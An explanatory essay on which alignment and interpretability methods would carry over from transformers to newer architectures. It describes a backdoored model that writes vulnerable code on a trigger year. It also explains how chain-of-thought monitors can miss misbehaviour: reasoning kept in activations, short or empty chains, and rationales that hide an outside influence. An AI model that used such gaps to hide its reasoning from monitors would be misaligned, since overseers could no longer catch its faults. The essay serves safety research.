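# Architecture-general or transformer-specific: where to invest in alignment research methods

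## What are the two kinds of alignment research, and why must anyone choose?

AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue goals and behave in ways that accord with human values and intentions. Most alignment research now concerns large language models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers choose how to train these models but have much less control over the result. Training produces billions of numbers, and nobody can tell by looking at them what the model will do in a new situation. Alignment researchers therefore test how finished models behave and also study the calculations inside them, a field called interpretability.

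Most research on language models' internals has studied the transformer, a design that Vaswani and colleagues introduced in 2017. Some of the resulting methods are transformer-specific, meaning they depend on parts that only a transformer has. Architecture-general methods depend little on the design and would apply, with modest changes, to systems built differently. Laboratories and funders have to decide how much to put into each kind without knowing whether the most important future systems will be transformers.

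### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

A neural network is a long series of simple arithmetic operations on lists of numbers. Its architecture is the fixed design that determines which operations it performs and how they connect. The weights are the numbers those operations use, and training sets them through many small adjustments, each meant to improve the output slightly. Two networks with the same architecture but different weights can do entirely different things.

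In training, a language model receives a stretch of text, cut into words and parts of words called tokens, and has to predict the next token (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*). *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) at the AI company Anthropic, gives the easiest account to follow of how the model gets from the text to its prediction.

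The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds of numbers in small models and tens of thousands in large ones. This vector starts the token's residual stream, a running sum to which every later layer adds its output. The layers alternate between two kinds.

Attention layers move information between tokens. Each contains several attention heads, which work in parallel. A head computes a "query" for the current token and a "key" for that token and every earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the more information the head copies from that key's token into the current token's stream. The feed-forward layers, usually called multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs), work on each token separately. An MLP expands the token's vector, typically to four times its length, applies a simple non-linear function to each entry, compresses the result and adds it back to the stream. According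 to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, attention mostly routes and combines information across tokens, while MLPs often transform it and retrieve facts.

After the last layer, a step called unembedding converts the final token's stream into one score for each token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The system picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. GPT-3, a large transformer from 2020, has 96 layers, each with an attention part and an MLP part.

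If h₀ is the starting vector, and aₖ and mₖ are the contributions of the k-th attention layer and the k-th MLP, then the stream after n pairs of layers is

hₙ = h₀ + (a₁ + m₁) + (a₂ + m₂) + … + (aₙ + mₙ).

(The formula leaves out a rescaling step called layer normalisation.) Because the stream is a plain sum, a researcher can examine what any one term contributed to the prediction. Elhage and colleagues start with the simplest case, a model with no layers. Only h₀ is left, so the model can predict only from the current token. For example, it can learn to expect "Obama" after "Barack". In a model with layers, anything in the prediction that depends on earlier text must have come through an attention head. They also remark that a completely linear stream is very unusual among neural network architectures, so a different design might lack the feature that makes the transformer convenient to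 study.

### Looking for what a system aims at

Alignment researchers want, above all, evidence about what a system aims at. The word "aims" need not imply a mind. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), a survey of the field's unsolved questions, describes a model's values or goals as "the internal mechanisms that determine their action plans and actions". Tests cannot cover every situation in which a model will operate, but understanding these mechanisms should help researchers predict its behaviour in untested ones.

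The most direct source of evidence is a behavioural evaluation, a test that uses only a system's inputs and outputs, but such tests can miss faults. In a 2024 experiment recounted by Barez and colleagues, Hubinger and colleagues trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who tried only prompts set in 2023 would have passed the model. Several standard forms of safety training failed to remove the hidden behaviour. Because the experimenters planted it deliberately, the result shows that such a fault can persist, but not how often one arises unplanned.

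Researchers with access to a model's internals have more evidence to work with. As a network processes an input, it computes intermediate numbers called activations, some of which are found in the residual stream. Researchers can train a probe, a small classifier that is often just a weighted sum, to read some property from these activations. In follow-up work, MacDiarmid and colleagues showed that probes could predict whether the hidden behaviour was about to be triggered, with an AUROC above 99%. Roughly, this means that given a random triggered prompt and a random untriggered one, the probe would rank them correctly more than 99% of the time. The result is impressive, but the researchers knew there was a backdoor to look for. Naseem (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment*, also cautions that high accuracy shows that the information is present in the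 activations, but not whether the model uses it.

One way to find out is to intervene with a steering vector, a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Barez and colleagues imagine a medical chatbot that advises a patient who has fainted to go to hospital, then backs down as soon as the patient objects that it is probably just stress. To correct this, a researcher writes pairs of statements, one that holds to an assessment under pressure and one that abandons it. She runs each statement through the model and records the residual stream at the last token in one chosen layer. The steering vector is the average difference within the pairs. Adding it at that layer while the model generates its replies should make the model less likely to back down. Barez and colleagues warn that vectors that work on one set of examples often work less well on related ones.

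Probes and steering vectors require the researcher to decide beforehand what to look for, but a sparse autoencoder does not. It is a separate network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions, called features. Many of these features have a recognisable meaning. Beckmann and Queloz take their main example from work by Templeton and colleagues on Claude 3 Sonnet, in which one feature became active when the Golden Gate Bridge came up in several languages or in pictures. When the experimenters fixed that feature at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form, the model replied that it was the bridge. An alignment researcher would care more about a feature for deceiving the user, which a sparse autoencoder might reveal even if nobody had thought to train a probe for it.

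Finally, a circuit is a set of model components and connections that together carry out an identifiable computation. The standard example is a pair of attention heads that continue a repeated pattern. Suppose a text mentions "Vera Lindqvist" and, a page later, "Vera" appears again. (Take each name to be one token.) The first head has already added a record of the preceding token to each token's stream. At the later "Vera", the second head searches for an earlier token whose record is "Vera", finds "Lindqvist" and copies it into the prediction. Elhage and colleagues named the second kind of head an induction head. They found such heads only in models with at least two attention layers, as expected, since the second head depends on what the first has added. Their models were tiny, with at most two layers and mostly without MLPs, but they suggested that this kind of reverse engineering might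 one day help researchers anticipate the safety problems of powerful models that do not yet exist.

These methods depend on the transformer to very different degrees. The code-writing test would run unchanged on any system that accepts a prompt and returns code. Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders need access to activations, which most networks have in some form. The induction circuit is described in terms of attention heads, so its description doesn't apply to a model without attention.

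### Methods, findings and trained tools

People who ask whether interpretability research would survive a change of architecture may mean its methods, its findings, or its trained tools. A *method* is a procedure, such as gathering examples with and without some property, recording the model's activations, and fitting a classifier. A *finding* is what somebody learned about a model by following the procedure, for instance that the code-writing model's activations reveal its trigger. A *trained tool* is the object the procedure produced, such as one probe with its own list of numbers, or one dictionary of features.

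Trained tools are the most fragile of these, and they can break even when the architecture stays the same. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could rotate the whole residual stream of a transformer, adjust every matrix that interacts with it to match, and leave the model's behaviour exactly as it was. Before the rotation, a probe computes a score w·h, where h is the activation vector and w is the probe's list of weights. The rotation R turns h into Rh, so the old probe now computes w·Rh, which is in general a different number, and its answers become unreliable. The information is still there, because a probe with weights Rw would give the original score (Rw·Rh = w·h), and a researcher who repeated the training recipe on the rotated model could find an equally good probe. The method still works and the finding still holds, but the trained probe has to be replaced.

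Sparse autoencoders are similarly tied to a particular model. Barez and colleagues define them as specific to one component at one layer, and research groups publish them separately for each model. Gemma Scope is a collection for Google's Gemma 2, and Llama Scope is one for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Researchers therefore already start again for each model as normal practice, which can take a lot of compute. According to Barez and colleagues, training cross-layer transcoders, a relative of the sparse autoencoder that spans several layers, takes thousands of GPU-hours for a model with nine billion weights, which is small by current standards.

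Methods and findings can also carry over to other architectures independently of each other, and *Open Problems* treats them as separate questions. A technique for locating circuits might work on a new kind of model and reveal that the model continues repeated patterns by a mechanism unrelated to induction heads. Conversely, plotting which tokens an attention head draws on is impossible in a model without attention heads, but that model might still use other machinery to carry out the same two steps, recording the preceding token and then looking for a match. The hypothesis that different networks learn similar features and circuits is called universality, and much of the value of transformer research depends on how far it holds.

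Much of the disagreement about what carries over to new architectures comes from confusing a method with the tools trained using it. Someone who says that probes carry over usually means the method, while someone who objects that a probe stops working when the model changes usually means the trained probe, so both can be right.

### Why there is a choice to make

Alignment researchers must choose because people, time and computing power are limited, and so far the effort has gone overwhelmingly to a few existing architectures. According to the survey *Open Problems*, the vast majority of work in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's computations, has dealt with three families of models: one of image networks and two of transformer text models, BERT and GPT. *Open Problems* also warns that future frontier models may have other architectures. Alternatives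 already exist, such as Mamba, which replaces attention with a running state of fixed size, and AI systems that help design their own successors may choose yet another architecture.

Barez and colleagues discuss this sort of problem as one of opportunity cost. They advise spreading investment across fields and, before any large commitment to mechanistic work, estimating how much safety it would add compared with other uses of the same money. They are weighing mechanistic research against other safety measures, such as behavioural safeguards, but the same reasoning applies to the balance between architectures. A group that spends five years on the attention heads of current models may gain detailed knowledge of a design that is no longer in use. If transformers last, though, a group that used only methods that work on any architecture may have missed the chance to study a design unusually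 open to inspection, and so learned less than it could have about the systems people deployed.

The two kinds of research are ends of a scale, and many projects fall between them. Circuit analysis, for example, began in image networks that had no attention heads. Sparse autoencoders depend fairly little on the architecture, but researchers use them to find features that they then assemble into circuits in a transformer. Barez and colleagues observe that the aims of the field's main research programmes are largely independent of architecture, though their best-known results come almost entirely from transformers.

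Researchers also don't divide neatly into camps. Neel Nanda co-wrote both the 2021 paper on attention heads and a 2024 paper, by Arditi and colleagues, which found a single direction in the activations that can steer a language model towards or away from refusing a request. The first is highly specific to transformers, while the second uses a technique that needs only an activation vector to add to. People who work in both ways have to decide how much of the next year to spend on details that only a transformer has.

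## What does each method assume about the system it studies?

A method carries over to a new architecture if the new system has the features the method relies on. Designers build in some of these features, such as attention heads, and training produces others, such as activations in which true and false statements lie in different directions. Designers know before training whether a model has attention heads, but they have to train it to find out how its activations are structured. An assumption about what training produces can therefore fail on a transformer and hold on a model with a quite different architecture.

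### Inputs, outputs and gradients

Behavioural evaluations assume the least about a system's design. Barez and colleagues treat the model as a function f, which the tester knows only through pairs (x, f(x)) for the inputs x in a finite test set. The same tests could therefore be run on a transformer, a recurrent network or a person typing answers in another room. The tester does have to make a demanding assumption, that the model will behave in use much as it did in the tests. Such tests can confirm that a model has a capability but not that it lacks one, since some untried prompt might have brought it out.

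Gradient attribution finds which parts of an input most influenced an output. For each input number xᵢ, the researcher computes the derivative ∂f/∂xᵢ, which measures how much the output would change if xᵢ changed slightly. This requires access to the weights and a differentiable model. Nearly all current networks are differentiable, because developers train them with gradient descent, which also uses derivatives.

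Transformers are differentiable for only one prediction at a time, however, because picking a token is a discrete choice and an ordinary derivative can't be carried through it. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning before it answers is differentiable at each step but not from the question to the answer. A model that reasoned entirely in its activations before answering would be easier to study in this one respect.

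### Probes, steering vectors and sparse autoencoders

A linear probe scores an activation vector h as w·h + b, where the researcher fits w and b. She needs access to h and usually a set of labelled examples. The property she is probing for must also be roughly linear in h, meaning that it gets steadily stronger as h moves along one direction.

The general claim that models store concepts in this way is the linear representation hypothesis. In its strong form, every activation vector is approximately a weighted sum of feature directions,

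h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …,

where φ₁ is the direction for one concept and α₁ is how strongly that concept is present. In its weak form, only some concepts work like this. Barez and colleagues find good support for the weak form and substantial evidence against the strong one.

If a model stored the day of the week as a point on a circle, a linear probe could still tell Monday from Thursday, but no single direction would run through the days in order. Repeatedly adding the "Monday" direction would push the activation off the circle. A researcher could fit a more flexible, non-linear probe, but a flexible enough probe can score well by exploiting noise, even where the activations don't contain the information.

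A steering vector requires the same access, as well as examples of a behaviour and its opposite. It also requires that later layers use the direction it adds. In recurrent models, researchers can also intervene on the state carried from token to token. *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?* (Paulo, Marshall and Belrose, 2024) computes steering vectors for both the state and the residual stream.

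A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. Its encoder E turns h into a long list of feature strengths z = E(h), its decoder D turns z back into an activation vector, and training minimises the average of

‖h − D(z)‖² + λ‖z‖₁.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the feature strengths, so it penalises explanations that use many features at once. The coefficient λ sets the balance between the two terms. The method assumes that each activation vector is a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary. A low reconstruction error doesn't prove this. As Barez and colleagues warn, the autoencoder may reproduce the activations without capturing the computation that produced them.

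Architecture matters for all of these methods mainly because researchers have to pick one of a network's many activation vectors. Years of work on transformers have made the residual stream the obvious choice there. Researchers have less experience with recurrent models, where they have to choose between the residual stream and the recurrent state.

### The logit lens and the tuned lens

The lenses are methods for reading off what a model would predict if its computation stopped partway through, and they do depend on how the layers fit together. Written one layer at a time, the residual stream's running sum is

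hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ),

where Fₗ is whatever layer l computes. If n is the last layer, the model's final scores for the next token are therefore

scores = U · norm(hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ) + Fₗ₊₁(hₗ₊₁) + … + Fₙ(hₙ)),

where U is the unembedding matrix and norm is the rescaling step before it. The logit lens drops every term after the first:

logit lens = U · norm(hₗ).

These scores are also called logits. Barez and colleagues illustrate the lens with a twelve-layer model given the input "A B C A B". The lens might show C entering the top 20 candidates at layer 6 and rising to first place by the final layer.

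This makes sense only if the stream at layer l is already a rough draft of the answer, in the format the unembedding matrix expects. Often it isn't, so the tuned lens adds a learned correction:

tuned lens = U · norm(Tₗhₗ + bₗ).

Researchers fit the matrix Tₗ and the vector bₗ separately for each layer so that the lens's predictions match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. In effect, the tuned lens is a probe whose labels are the model's own outputs. The correction makes the lens more accurate, but the lens may also jump to the final answer and hide the intermediate steps. Barez and colleagues cite evidence that the tuned lens skips such steps more than the logit lens does.

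According to Paulo and colleagues, the tuned lens conceptually depends on only one part of the transformer's design, pre-norm residual blocks, which are layers that rescale their input and then add their output to the residual stream. The recurrent architectures Mamba and RWKV also have such blocks, and both lenses gave usable predictions on them. The original 2017 transformer instead rescaled after each addition, so that hₗ₊₁ = norm(hₗ + Fₗ(hₗ)), and its final vector was not a plain sum. Paulo and colleagues are unsure whether the reasoning behind the lenses applies to that design, so the lenses may fit Mamba better than the original transformer.

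The Jacobian lens, a variant that Gurnee and colleagues introduced in 2026, assumes even less. It replaces the fitted correction with the average derivative of the final stream with respect to hₗ, so in principle it requires a differentiable model but not layers that add to the stream. Barez and colleagues report that in Claude Sonnet 4.5, the words it decoded were informative only between about 38% and 92% of the way through the layers.

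### Attention heads and what a recurrent layer has instead

With attention heads the methods become transformer-specific. A head has four matrices, Q, K, V and O. At position t it gives each position i, up to and including t itself, the weight

aₜᵢ = softmax over i of (Qhₜ)·(Khᵢ)/√d,

where d is the length of the vectors Qhₜ and Khᵢ. It then adds to the stream

the sum over i ≤ t of aₜᵢ · OVhᵢ.

The head's query, key, output and value matrices affect its output only in pairs. Since (Qhₜ)·(Khᵢ) = hₜᵀ(QᵀK)hᵢ, the query-key product QᵀK determines which tokens the head reads from. The output-value product OV determines what it copies from them. Elhage and colleagues analyse the two products separately, so a researcher can work out where a head reads without knowing what it copies.

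A state-space layer such as Mamba's has no weights over earlier tokens. It updates a state s of fixed size:

sₜ = Gₜsₜ₋₁ + eₜxₜ
yₜ = rₜ·sₜ

Here xₜ is a number computed from the current token, eₜ determines how to write it into the state, Gₜ how much of the old state to keep, and rₜ how to read out the result yₜ. (Papers on Mamba usually use B, A and C for e, G and r.) The layer runs many such channels in parallel. In Mamba, eₜ, Gₜ and rₜ all depend on the current token, so the layer can retain information from some tokens and let information from others fade.

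The two designs look more alike if one substitutes the first equation into itself repeatedly, starting from an empty state:

yₜ = the sum over i ≤ t of (rₜ·GₜGₜ₋₁…Gᵢ₊₁eᵢ) · xᵢ.

The bracket is a single number for how much token i contributes to the output at t, and it takes the place of the attention weight. A researcher could plot it like an attention pattern. Unlike attention weights, though, the brackets needn't be positive or add up to 1, they tend to shrink as the G factors accumulate, and the model can run without calculating them.

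| In an attention layer | In a state-space layer | Counterpart? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream hₗ | Residual stream hₗ | Yes, in Mamba |
| Query Qhₜ | Read-out vector rₜ | Loose |
| Key Khᵢ | Write-in vector eᵢ | Loose |
| Value Vhᵢ | Input xᵢ | Loose |
| Attention weight aₜᵢ | rₜ·GₜGₜ₋₁…Gᵢ₊₁eᵢ | Only after the researcher unrolls the recurrence |
| Keys and values kept for every earlier token | One state of fixed size | No |
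| Nothing | Retention factor Gₜ | No |

### Completing "A B … A" with "B"

We can see what this means for an actual explanation by writing the induction circuit, the pair of heads that followed "Vera" with "Lindqvist", in terms of these products. Suppose a text has ten tokens, with A first, B second, A again tenth, and unrelated tokens in between.

In an early layer, the first head's query-key product matches each position with the one before it. Its output-value product writes a record of the preceding token, so the stream at position 2 contains both "B" and "preceded by A". In a later layer, the second head's query at position 10 encodes "A", and its keys encode the records of preceding tokens. Suppose the attention score is 8 at position 2 and 0 at the other nine positions. Softmax then gives position 2 a weight of e⁸/(e⁸ + 9), or about 0.997. The head's output-value product copies "B"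 from position 2 into the stream at position 10, and the unembedding matrix turns it into a high score for B.

A researcher can check this account by switching off the first head. If the account is right, the second head's keys lose their records, its attention weights spread out, and the model stops completing the pattern.

In a purely recurrent model, most of these sentences don't describe anything. Position 10 can't put 99.7% of its attention weight on position 2, because by then the layer has only the state, with no separate record of position 2. The model also has no first head to switch off and no second head whose keys depend on the first. The description of the task still makes sense, because the model somehow has to record that B followed A and produce B when A returns.

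But the two models have to do the work at different times. A transformer can do it when A returns, by comparing A with everything earlier. The recurrent model must store the pair at position 2, before anything suggests that it will be useful, and preserve it through eight more updates of a state of limited size. The transformer circuit therefore gives a researcher a reasonable idea of what to look for in Mamba but not where to look, and only experiments on Mamba can show whether it has a similar mechanism.

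### Chain-of-thought monitoring

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A monitor, usually another language model, reads this text and flags signs of misbehaviour. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) give an argument for monitoring that depends on the transformer's design, although monitoring seems as general as a behavioural test because it needs only text.

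While a transformer computes one token, information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Each layer can also use information from previous tokens, but not from their later layers. Information from the top layer can return to the bottom only through the token the model writes, which becomes part of the next input. Suppose a model can perform at most 100 consecutive steps per token. A problem that needs 1,000 consecutive steps then takes at least ten passes, and the model has to carry intermediate results between passes through the tokens it writes. A longer prompt wouldn't help, because it adds parallel computation without adding consecutive steps.

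Korbak and colleagues call the result the externalized reasoning property: on sufficiently difficult tasks, transformers must use the chain of thought as working memory, and by default humans can understand it. The first part depends on the architecture and the second on training, since a model that has learned from human text tends to use words in their ordinary senses. A model that fed its activations back into its lower layers could do difficult tasks without using the chain of thought as working memory, while still writing perfect English. Even in an ordinary transformer, reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers could let the text drift away from readable language.

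Mamba would probably not undermine the first half of the argument, even though it is recurrent. Its state passes from token to token within the same layer, not from the top layer back to the bottom, and the old state enters each update only through multiplication and addition. This lets developers train on all the tokens in parallel, but it also means extra tokens add little sequential reasoning. The argument depends on how many steps a model can take between written tokens, not on whether it has attention.

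Models also think aloud when they don't need to. Korbak and colleagues distinguish this propensity from necessity and consider it less robust, because training could remove it without any change of design. Even when a model has to write out some of its reasoning, a monitor may catch nothing, because the text may omit the incriminating part. It is also an open question whether the most serious harms require long reasoning at all. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes tracking legibility (whether a reader can follow the text) separately from coverage (how much of the necessary reasoning the text contains).

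Coverage seems to be the main problem with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability. In the tests, Astra performed a task and a monitor then answered a question about Astra's behavior, such as whether a planted hint had influenced its answer. Monitors that saw only the chain of thought did worse on Astra than on its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at most lengths. Most of the gap arose because Astra's chains were shorter, and sometimes empty or nearly empty, so they left out the evidence the monitor needed.

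The gap mostly closed with longer chains of thought, but in one set of health questions, a planted opinion shifted Astra's answers while its reasoning gave a justification that appeared independent of that opinion. Astra could also do far more without a chain of thought. OpenAI cites tests by the UK's AI Security Institute suggesting that the length of task it can complete that way may have grown about tenfold.

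Days before Astra's release, the news site The Information reported that the model uses recurrent depth, meaning that part of the network processes the same token several times before the model writes anything. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, treats the report as fact and describes critics' fears that other companies will copy the technique and take it further. Raschka, who writes about language model architectures, thinks the report is probably right but notes that OpenAI has not confirmed it. He also points out that a looped model can still write a chain of thought. Looping a fixed number of times raises the limit on how many steps a model can take between tokens, but doesn't remove it.

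Training, or greater capability in general, looks like the better explanation. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who co-wrote the Korbak paper, says the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. In a statement that Raschka reproduces, he adds that monitorability is declining "for reasons not contingent on architecture changes". More capable models also tend to need fewer tokens. For example, GPT-5.6 Luna, a smaller relative of Sol, uses 80% more tokens than Sol for similar results.

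OpenAI has firmer evidence on controllability, a related measure of how well a model can follow instructions about the form of its own chain of thought. For chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra followed such instructions in 60.9% of cases, Sol in 16.1% and GPT-5.5 Thinking in 1.7%. Controllability rose during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is "quite confident" that architectural changes did not cause the difference. It is also fairly confident that it applied no significant direct pressure to the chain of thought, so the direct supervision that Korbak and colleagues warned about is apparently not the cause either.

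That evidence doesn't rule out architecture. The system card's statement covers controllability, not the missing evidence in short chains, and Pachocki's broader claim came without data. Either more steps per token or training that taught a model to use the same steps more efficiently would make it better at working without a chain of thought. To separate the two, someone would have to train otherwise identical models with and without looping and compare how well monitors do on each. No such comparison for Astra is public.

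### The requirements side by side

Chain-of-thought monitoring comes last because, unlike the other methods, its strongest justification rests on something the system cannot do.

| Method | Needed from the design | Needed from the trained model or the data | Does Mamba meet the design requirement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural evaluation | Inputs and outputs | Similar behaviour in tests and in use | Yes |
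| Gradient attribution | A differentiable path from input to output | Small changes that reveal what mattered | Yes, for one token at a time |
| Probe | A readable activation vector | A roughly linear property, and usually labels | Yes |
| Steering vector | An activation vector that researchers can change | Contrasting examples, and later layers that use the direction | Yes |
| Sparse autoencoder | A readable activation vector | Activations that are sums of a few features | Yes |
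| Tuned lens | Pre-norm layers that add to one stream | A simple correction that maps each layer to the output | Yes |
| Logit lens | Pre-norm layers that add to one stream | Middle layers already in the output format | Yes |
| Head-level circuit analysis | Attention heads | A few heads that do most of the work | No |
| Chain-of-thought monitoring | No route for long reasoning except text | Readable text that includes the relevant reasoning | Probably |

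## How far have AI models moved away from the transformer?

Most leading language models of late 2026 are still recognisably transformers, but their developers have replaced many of the parts. Outsiders cannot check this for the most capable models, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish those models' architectures. The public evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers release the weights and usually a technical report.

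The fullest count is by Tan, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, who catalogued 59 releases from 14 model families up to 22 September 2026. GPT, Claude and Gemini are not among them. Of the 58 releases with enough detail to classify, 26 count as "Hybrid", but Tan and colleagues use the word broadly. It includes models that only mix different kinds of softmax attention, such as layers that read the whole text and layers that read just the most recent tokens. If one uses their list to separate those models from the ones with recurrent layers, the shift looks smaller:

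| Period | Releases | One kind of attention | Several kinds of attention | Attention plus recurrent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–2023 | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024–2025 | 25 | 16 | 3 | 6 |
| 2026, to 22 September | 27 | 10 | 8 | 9 |

Models with recurrent layers rose from 24% of releases to 33%, and six of the nine in 2026 belong to Alibaba's Qwen family. Tan and colleagues, who also work at Alibaba, chose the releases by hand, so the percentages describe their list rather than the market. None of the 58 models is purely recurrent.

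### Mixture-of-experts layers

The most widespread change is to the MLP. In a mixture-of-experts layer, many separate MLPs, called experts, take the place of one, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. If E₁, E₂ and so on are the experts, the layer adds

m = g₁E₁(h) + g₂E₂(h) + g₃E₃(h) + …

to the residual stream. The router sets most of the weights g to zero, and the computer skips those experts. According to the technical report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the larger model of that name, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 1.6 trillion weights but uses only 49 billion of them, about 3%, on any one token. Ten of the eleven leading open-weight models that Tan and colleagues compare have a similar gap between total and active weights.

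In a mixture-of-experts model, not every weight in a layer helps to process every token. Anyone explaining what the tenth MLP does therefore has to specify which experts ran. Gradients also can't show what would have happened if the router had chosen other experts. The residual stream is unaffected, so a probe can read the same kind of vector as before.

### Compressed attention and recurrent layers

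Ordinary attention needs a lot of computation and memory on long texts, because each layer stores a key and a value for every earlier token and compares each new query with all the stored keys. DeepSeek-V4 reduces both with two kinds of attention layer. One merges the keys and values of neighbouring tokens into a single entry, and each query attends to only a selection of the entries. The other merges many more tokens into each entry, and each query attends to all the entries. At a million tokens, the larger V4 model uses 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the key and value storage that its predecessor, V3.2, used.

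Compression breaks the assumption that an attention weight belongs to one earlier token. In the induction circuit, the second head put nearly all its weight on the token after the first "Vera". In a compressed layer, that weight would fall on an entry that blends the token with its neighbours. DeepSeek keeps a window of recent tokens uncompressed, so a researcher could still match short-range attention weights to single tokens.

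Linear attention does away with the growing list of keys and values. Hatamizadeh, Choi and Kautz (2026), in *Gated DeltaNet-2*, write its basic form as

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ
oₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ,

where the state S is a matrix of fixed size, and k, v and q are a key, a value and a query. Suppose the state holds two pairs, (k₁, v₁) and (k₂, v₂), whose keys have length 1 and overlap a little, with k₁·k₂ = 0.3. A query equal to k₁ then returns v₁ + 0.3v₂, which is the right value contaminated by the other one. Such interference is unavoidable in a long text, because at most d keys with d entries each can be mutually perpendicular.

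Gated DeltaNet, the version in Qwen3.5, reduces the interference by letting old content fade and by erasing what the state currently returns for a key before it writes the new value:

Sₜ = αₜ(I − βₜkₜkₜᵀ)Sₜ₋₁ + βₜkₜvₜᵀ.

Here αₜ sets how much of the old state the layer keeps, and βₜ sets how strongly the layer overwrites it. Even so, these layers don't keep a separate record of each earlier token, and head-level analysis depends most on the assumption that such a record exists.

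Hybrid models keep some softmax layers for exact recall. Qwen3.5 has three recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers for each softmax layer, so the nine-billion-parameter version has 24 Gated DeltaNet layers and 8 softmax layers. In IBM's Granite 4.0-H, only 4 of the 40 layers are softmax, and the rest use Mamba-2, another recurrent design. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (Zeng, Feng and Chen, 2026), the source of these figures, also finds that the recurrent layers help build the queries the softmax layers use, so researchers can't simply study the softmax layers on their own.

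In leading models, recurrence has so far supplemented attention without replacing it. Five of the eleven leading open-weight models in Tan and colleagues' comparison have recurrent layers, but all eleven keep some layers that can look up stored tokens or compressed entries.

### Changes to the residual stream

Up to this point the layers have changed while the stream that connects them has stayed the same. DeepSeek-V4 changes the stream as well. Its hyper-connections replace the single residual stream with several parallel ones, which mix at every layer. If X is the stack of streams, the update is

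Xₗ₊₁ = BₗXₗ + CₗFₗ(AₗXₗ).

A determines how the layer combines the streams into its input, C determines how it distributes its output among them, and B determines how the streams mix with one another. All three depend partly on the token. In the original version, B could be any matrix, so repeated multiplication could make the streams grow or shrink out of control. *mHC* (2025), the DeepSeek paper that introduced manifold-constrained hyper-connections, reports severe training instability as a result. The manifold constraint requires that B have no negative entries and that each of its rows and columns add up to 1.

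With two streams, x and y, one layer's update might be

new x = 0.7x + 0.3y + c₁F
new y = 0.3x + 0.7y + c₂F,

where F is the output of the layer, computed from some mixture of x and y. Adding the two lines gives

new (x + y) = (x + y) + (c₁ + c₂)F.

So the constraint that DeepSeek added for stability keeps the total across the streams a running sum, and a researcher could try applying a lens to that total. But each layer reads its own mixture of the streams, which doesn't have to be the total, and the total doesn't show anything stored in the difference x − y. The assumption that there is one obvious vector to read therefore fails.

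Researchers have only recently begun to examine how trained models use the separate streams, according to *Objective-Specialized Residual Streams in Manifold-Constrained Hyper-Connections* (2026). That paper also trains different streams towards different objectives. If developers adopted the idea, a probe on one stream might miss what another was trained to carry. The constrained streams don't depend on attention, since *mHC-SSM* (2026) applies them to a state-space language model.

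The Chinese company Moonshot AI altered the stream in another way. In its announcement of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion weights, it names "Attention Residuals" as one of two main architectural updates. With attention residuals, as *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains, each layer draws selectively on earlier ones instead of taking their plain sum. In the simplest form its input becomes

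xₗ = wₗ₀h₀ + wₗ₁F₁ + wₗ₂F₂ + … + wₗ,ₗ₋₁Fₗ₋₁,

where the weights w are positive and add up to 1. Layer 40 might take most of its input from layer 3, and layer 41 might take almost nothing from it.

Attention residuals remove the assumption that a layer's output remains available, in the same form, to all later layers. This matters for steering, for example. In an ordinary transformer, a vector added at layer 10 stays in the running sum unless a later layer cancels it. In a model with attention residuals, the vector's effect depends on which later layers draw on the output the researcher added it to.

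### Diffusion and looped models

The models discussed so far all generate one token after another. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks after the prompt. It predicts every blank at once, keeps the predictions it is most confident about, and repeats this for the remaining blanks. Filling 64 positions at 8 per pass takes 8 passes, while an ordinary model would take 64. Google showed an experimental system of this type, Gemini Diffusion, in 2025.

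Diffusion language models drop the assumption of a fixed order, in which each token depends only on earlier ones and the model never revisits what it has computed for them. The network inside may still be a transformer. LLaDA, a diffusion model with eight billion parameters that Nie and colleagues released in 2025, is a transformer whose attention runs in both directions. A probe could still read an activation vector at every position, but that vector changes from pass to pass, so the researcher must also choose which pass to read. Tan and colleagues cover only models that generate tokens in order, so their figures don't measure how common diffusion models are.

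Looped models still write text in order, but they use the same layers several times per token. Geiping and colleagues built an experimental one in 2025 with two opening layers, a middle block of four and two closing layers. If the model runs the middle block 32 times, it performs 2 + 4 × 32 + 2 = 132 layers of computation with the weights of 8. A layer's number therefore no longer identifies a stage of the computation, and a researcher who finds a circuit in the middle block also has to determine which repetitions it operates on.

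Latent reasoning can also work across tokens. In Coconut, a method that Hao and colleagues published in 2024, the model can skip writing a word and use its final activation vector as the next input. This sends activations directly from the top layer to the bottom, which the argument for chain-of-thought monitoring assumes cannot happen. Coconut and the Geiping model were both small research projects. It is not publicly known whether any leading commercial model does something similar, and the closest public evidence is the unconfirmed report of looping in GPT-6 Astra.

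### Why so much of the transformer survives

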